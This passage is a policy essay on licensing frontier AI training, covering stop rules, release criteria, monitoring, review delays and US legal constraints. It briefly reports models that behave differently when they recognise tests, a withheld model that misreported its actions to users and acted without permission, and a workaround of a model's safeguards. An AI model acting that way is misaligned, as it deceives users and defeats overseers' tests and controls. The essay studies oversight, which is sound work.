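The rule will sometimes stop a run for no good reason. Suppose the forecasts for hold points are unbiased and their errors have a standard deviation of 4. The chance of a score 8 or more points above its forecast is then about 2.3% at each hold point. If the errors are independent, about 9% of runs with four hold points would stop at least once. The authority could accept that rate if it usually cleared false alarms within days, but not if each one took months.

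Avin would also have the developer alert other researchers and pay for research into the unexpected behavior. That is a sensible addition, since other companies' training runs could produce the same behavior.

A stop rule can respond to what a model does as well as to its score. In August 2026 OpenAI described a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default. But the monitoring takes a lot of compute, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the amount used by the model activity it covered.

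But OpenAI's staff answer to OpenAI. Under a permit, the outside monitor would get the same alert and could order the pause. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The hypothetical model would probably not count as such a risk at the halfway point, when it scored 52. With a stop rule in the permit, the authority could act then without proving that a catastrophe was close.

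### Acceptance criteria for release

The acceptance criteria in a nuclear license work because an inspector can measure the finished plant, and what is measured, such as the distance between two cables, doesn't change under inspection. Trained AI models only partly meet these conditions. Evaluators can measure a model's abilities, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

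The hypothetical model has finished training with a score of 72. It could still be released, because crossing the danger threshold triggers stronger safeguards, not a ban. Under Smith's proposal, the developer would get a license to deploy only if it showed that the model behaves safely and fixed any problems found in testing. One criterion, set in the dossier before training, could be that outside experts given two weeks cannot get a score above 50 from the public version, which would refuse or filter dangerous requests.

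Some criteria could compare the model with its predecessor. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company had not released GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. GPT-6.1 Astra would have broken a rule that a new model may not deceive users more often than the last one. Such a rule also needs an absolute limit, or a company that started with a deceptive model could keep releasing equally deceptive ones.

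OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model of GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning. Refusing to license a trained model therefore wastes less than refusing to license a finished reactor, and an authority should find refusal easier than Justice Douglas feared it would be for the Fermi 1 reactor.

But if developers can easily retake a test, an unacceptable model is more likely to pass by luck. Suppose such a model has a 20% chance of passing each time. If the developer adjusts it slightly between attempts and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The authority should count the attempts and use new questions each time. The dossier can specify the ability to be tested and the pass mark in advance, but the questions should stay secret, or the developer could train the model to answer them.

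### Reopening an approval

The NRC can require changes to a reactor it has already approved because the reactor stays where it is and its owner needs the license to keep running it. Similarly, the authority can order a developer to change, restrict or switch off a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Such an order can't control a model whose weights are public, because anyone may have a copy.

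Under Avin's plan, a developer would lose exclusive control of its model after some years. Following an audit, the model would either become open source or pass to a national or international body. Publishing the weights ends most of the authority's power over the model, so it should require separate approval, on stricter terms than access through the developer's servers.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why approvals need to be provisional. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. Long tasks give a persistent model more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a short test may end before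 that happens.

In this case, the company reopened its own decision. A permit would have to list the events that require a developer to return to the authority. One could be any new prompting method or tool that raises the model's score on the danger test by at least 5 points. Suppose that six months after release, users discover a prompt that raises the public version's score from 48, a passing score, to 60. The developer would have to report it, and the authority could order the developer to block biological questions until the model passed again. As with adequate protection at a nuclear plant, the developer could not refuse to make the change because of its cost.

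### A public record of forecasts and results

People learned from the forecasts published in environmental impact statements only when the forecasts were specific and someone later measured the outcome. AI training can meet both conditions fairly easily, because capability tests produce numbers and outcomes are measured at the hold points.

Secrecy is the main difficulty. A developer will not want rivals to learn its methods, and a detailed account of how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. The authority could publish the forecast, the upper bound and the score, and keep the methods and test questions confidential.

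Each result then changes the margin for the next application. Suppose the developer's six earlier runs had an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points. This run was forecast to score 50 and scored 72, an error of 22 points. Adding it to the record raises the average error to about 3 points and the standard deviation to about 11. If the developer forecasts 50 again, the chance of reaching 70 is now about 10%, up from 3.4%, so the developer will have to install the stronger safeguards first.

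The record also discourages dishonest forecasts when the authority combines it with the other tools. A developer that forecasts too high has to pay for safeguards it may not need, and one that forecasts too low will probably trigger the stop rule. These incentives depend on outsiders running the tests, because a developer that controlled both the forecast and the score could make them agree.

OpenAI has proposed part of such a record. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The company leaves open where the first threshold should be and how to pass it. It has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, and suggests using perplexity with other tests to judge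 when a model reaches a threshold.

Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so it is convenient for deciding when a review is due but a poor guide to dangerous abilities. The published figures would show how well OpenAI can forecast only if the company also published a prediction before each run.

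## Delay, expertise and legal authority

Developers replace their leading AI models so quickly that a slow authority could block a training run by taking too long to decide. Models "often come and go in just 10-15 months", according to the Out of Control newsletter article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes licensing. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and was testing Astra by early August.

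### Measured review times

The environmental impact statements that US agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The median for 2019 to 2024 was 2.8 years. About 41% of the 2024 statements took no more than two years, which is now the statutory limit. Of the 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

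The NRC has recently approved construction permits ahead of schedule. It planned to spend 27 months on Kemmerer Unit 1, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*, but the commissioners authorized the permit 22 months after the formal review began. *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the permit for a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee took 14 months, four months less than planned.

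| Review | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Impact statements finished in 2024 | Notice of intent to final statement, median | 26 months |
| Kemmerer Unit 1, Wyoming | Start of formal review to authorization | 22 months |
| Four gas-cooled reactors, Texas | Schedule the NRC says it met | 18 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Start of formal review to decision | 14 months |
| First human trial of a drug | Waiting period, unless the FDA objects | 30 days |

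Only the drug trial's waiting period is short compared with the time a leading AI model stays current.

### The regulator's time and the applicant's time

These figures include time spent by both the regulator and the applicant. The time recorded for an impact statement also includes periods when the applicant is changing the project, funding has stopped or another agency is late. Agencies have not consistently recorded these pauses, so the Council could not subtract them. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

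Much of the work on a reactor permit happens before the formal review. TerraPower said it had worked with NRC staff for more than four years to get its permit, according to Construction Owners' *NRC approves Natrium reactor permit*. The developers of the Texas reactors had been discussing the design with the agency since 2018 (Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*), and the Clinch River site had held an early site permit since 2019. The recent reviews were short partly because the applicants had settled many questions beforehand.

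Out of Control cites an estimate that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. But that period runs from discovery to registration, so it includes laboratory research and trials as well as the FDA's review. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main burden of approval regulation is the experiments a company must run beforehand, and a faster agency decision would not remove it. The FDA can review a proposal for a first human trial in 30 days because the sponsor has already done the animal studies.

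An applicant for a training permit would need time for small-scale runs, which it would probably do anyway, and for security, which could take much longer. The authority would then have to check the forecast and inspect the site. If the developer replaces its leading model every 12 months, a 30-day review would take up about 8% of the year, and a 14-month review would end after the model had been replaced. The review could add almost no delay if the authority did it while the developer was still installing chips. The hypothetical permit requires explicit approval for the main run, so the law would need to set a deadline for that decision and fund enough staff to meet it.

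### What approval regulation needs

Speed is useful only if the regulator can make a sound decision. Carpenter and Ezell use drug regulation to work out what an approval regime requires.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A specific molecule | A model that users and developers keep modifying |
| Experiments that reveal the risk | Trials that look for known injuries in large samples | Tests limited mostly to harms that people have imagined |
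| A regulator that can see and judge the tests | Registered trials and an established profession of outside experts | Incomplete records and few outsiders with full access |
| Control of unapproved activity | Doctors and insurers that deal mainly in approved products | Large data centers are visible, but small or foreign projects may escape notice |

The first condition matters because regulators learn by pooling data. When thousands of patients take the same molecule, they provide evidence about one product. But if a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) or connects it to new tools, an incident with the old version may reveal little about the new one.

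Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with regulators' stress tests of financial institutions. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Similarly, a red team can miss a danger because nobody thought to look for it.

Frontier AI also receives far less supervision than banks do. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Even the FDA, with its long experience, has trouble getting companies to complete the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

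A group of experts that the AI Now Institute brought together concluded that the FDA's methods fit particular uses of AI best, because an evaluator can check whether a product does its job safely. Those methods fit general-purpose models poorly, since nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. But the group also saw approval before sale as potentially the strongest point for a regulator to intervene. Regulation can also create the expertise it depends on. The FDA's power to keep a drug off the market made companies do research and keep records, which produced much of the expertise that regulators now rely on.

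### The case for policy experiments

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, but propose learning from lighter rules first, as drug regulators did. The 1906 US drug law let the government inspect products and remove them from sale, but did not require approval beforehand. Congress required a safety review in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved.

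Regulators could learn from registration and reporting rules for AI which systems a law should cover, which tests are informative and how developers try to avoid the rules. Drug regulators have also learned to use surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as tumor growth, that stand in for outcomes such as survival. An AI equivalent would be a score partway through training that reliably predicts a dangerous ability later.

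Carpenter and Ezell concede that, under this plan, a severe harm could occur before anyone has learned from experience. Reporting rules are a sensible way to build a record of forecasts, but they would give little protection against a training run that is already likely to cross a danger threshold.

### Who would judge the evidence

The obvious American candidate to issue training permits is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models companies submit voluntarily. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing and calls for at least $100 million a year. Issuing training permits would require more expertise than the pre-release reviews Sexton proposes, because staff would have to judge forecasts as well as test models.

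The way a regulator is funded can encourage regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute's experts warned that the FDA, whose reviews are paid for by industry fees, must in return account to the companies for its budget. Sexton sees a similar danger in having AI companies pay private auditors licensed by the government, since the auditors could come to give approval automatically. Funding from Congress would avoid these conflicts but leave the regulator dependent on politicians.

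Companies that need repeated approvals also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell count this as a benefit, because a drug company with new products in development will take care to comply. The same incentive could also discourage a company from challenging a bad decision. A public record of forecasts and results would let outsiders see whether the regulator had been too lenient or too strict.

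### The debate over an FDA for AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting developers release advanced models only once the models were "proven safe", as with drugs. The White House soon softened that position, but his comments revived an older debate.

Critics object most strongly to delay. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. *Out of Control* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. *Out of Control* cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths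 a year, and says officials are too cautious because nobody blames them for such deaths.

The example shows that delay can cause deaths, but not every permit has to be slow. The FDA lets trials begin after 30 days. People can keep using existing AI models during a review, so they lose only the extra benefit the new model would have brought in that time. Sexton would reduce this loss by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure early access and putting time limits on any decision to block a model. Out of Control also accepts early access for cybersecurity defenders, but not mandatory approval.

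The critics also expect licensing to favor incumbents, because large companies can pay lawyers and survive a postponed launch more easily than startups and university laboratories can. The best response is to apply the rule only to the largest training runs, which small organizations can't afford anyway. This works less well if training becomes cheaper, because the authority then has to choose between covering more small developers and missing some dangerous models.

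Castro warns that officials could use approval to punish a company they dislike, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. The danger is real, but the government already influenced releases in 2026 without a licensing law. Sexton says the order against Anthropic's Fable model followed another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards, not a systematic comparison with other models. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the informal system may be worse, because a licensing statute would require public reasons and provide a way to appeal. Even a statute can't guarantee a regulator's independence, as Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner showed.

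The comparison with drugs is also flawed, because a drug has a few intended uses, while a general-purpose model has so many that no test could show they are all safe. Castro also considers a model closer to a publication than to a medicine. These are good arguments against requiring a developer to prove a model safe in every respect. They are weaker against Sexton's proposal, which concentrates on catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Castro would instead address cyberattacks by repairing insecure software, which would be worthwhile with or without licensing. But repairs take time and would do nothing about biological weapons.

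### How the arguments change before training

Nearly all of this debate is about release. The argument from delay is weaker if the authority reviews a training run while the developer is still preparing for it, because no finished model sits unused, but stronger if chips sit idle during the review. Refusing permission to train also prevents anyone from learning what benefits the model would have had.

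The worry about political control is stronger when a license is required before training rather than before release. A company that officials treat unfairly can then point only to a forecast instead of test results, which leaves officials more room to favor one applicant over another. Incumbents could also gain a larger advantage. In the hypothetical permit, a developer with a good forecasting record needs a smaller safety margin, so a newcomer with no record might have to install expensive safeguards that an established competitor could avoid.

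A training run is easier to define than a model that people keep changing, because it has a location, a starting date and a planned amount of compute. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large runs, some later modifications or the data centers themselves, because someone can steal and misuse an unreleased model, while an abandoned drug usually poses little danger. The condition about experiments is much harder to meet, as it is for any license granted on a forecast.

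### The need for a statute

Congress would probably have to create a permit for frontier AI training. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no US agency has the authority to impose general limits on frontier AI development. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorize the EPA to push power companies from coal toward other sources. Controls on AI training would almost certainly raise a major question too.

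*Loper Bright* (2024) added a second obstacle by ending the courts' deference to agencies on what statutes mean. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting rule, might support collecting information about training runs, but Mark and Scher consider a supply law a risky basis for restricting models. A new statute should make clear that the authority may stop a training run, though it would not have to list every measure.

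Courts still defer to agencies on technical predictions, so a court might read an AI authority's powers strictly but accept its reasoned judgment about a forecast.

Writing the rules could take longer than reviewing an application. Under ordinary procedure, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days or more open for public comment, then up to 90 days in a second review. Approval to collect information can take longer still. Mark and Scher give a total of 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 once the final review is included. These delays could recur whenever the authority changed its tests, though not with every permit.

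Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the authority from much of this procedure. The exemption would help the authority keep up with new training methods, but it would remove a chance for companies and outside scientists to object to a bad rule. Congress could reduce this problem by putting the danger standard in the statute and letting the authority quickly update only the technical tests, provided it publishes its reasons.

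### Free speech

Castro and Out of Control both compare approval of AI models with prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before publication. US courts are very suspicious of such restrictions, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects model development.

The closest cases concern software. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a researcher challenged the license he needed to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code, which people can read, as expression, but the appeals court did not extend this to code meant only for a machine. The case is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, which people don't use to communicate ideas. They also expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that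 person's protected speech.

If training counts as protected speech, a license would generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify a refusal. Putting that burden on the government conflicts with Belfield's proposal that the developer must show that a run is safe enough. A licensing process with no deadline for a decision would also be vulnerable to legal challenge.

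These safeguards may be unnecessary if the rule does not depend on what anyone says. A compute threshold plausibly meets that condition. A rule based on a forecast of whether the model will explain how to make a biological weapon is more closely tied to content, so a court might require it to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly limited to that purpose. Preventing such weapons could meet that standard. A complete ban on development would be harder to defend than a license requirement, because courts might demand proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

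### Due process once a permit exists

The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew it, because his contract did not entitle him to renewal. Mark and Scher think a developer is unlikely to be entitled to build a model that doesn't exist yet, but money already spent could support a claim. They advise lawmakers to state exactly when an entitlement begins.

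A training permit could authorize training only up to the next hold point. The developer would then have a weaker claim to continue if the model failed a test there. To revoke permission between hold points, the authority would normally have to give notice and hold a hearing first. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies, and in 1908 the Supreme Court let officials seize spoiled food before hearing its owner. A stop rule should therefore specify which results justify an immediate halt and how soon afterward the developer can contest it. Mark and Scher leave open whether the government might also owe compensation for investment lost because of a restriction.

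### Developers abroad

A national training permit does not bind a developer that trains its model in another country. Castro argues that American companies would bear the cost while people could still download powerful models released abroad. Carpenter and Ezell likewise warn that strict rules could drive laboratories and data centers to countries with weaker ones.

Rules on release can apply to a foreign company that wants to sell in the United States. A rule on training can't do so directly, but Congress could require foreign developers to show that they met similar standards abroad before they sell in the US market. That would influence companies that need American customers, but not a foreign military laboratory or a group that publishes its weights for free.

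A national permit could still reduce the chance of theft or an accident at the companies it covers. Its effect on worldwide risk would depend on how far ahead those companies were and whether other countries adopted similar rules. Countries do not always compete by weakening their standards. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation but later moved toward it.
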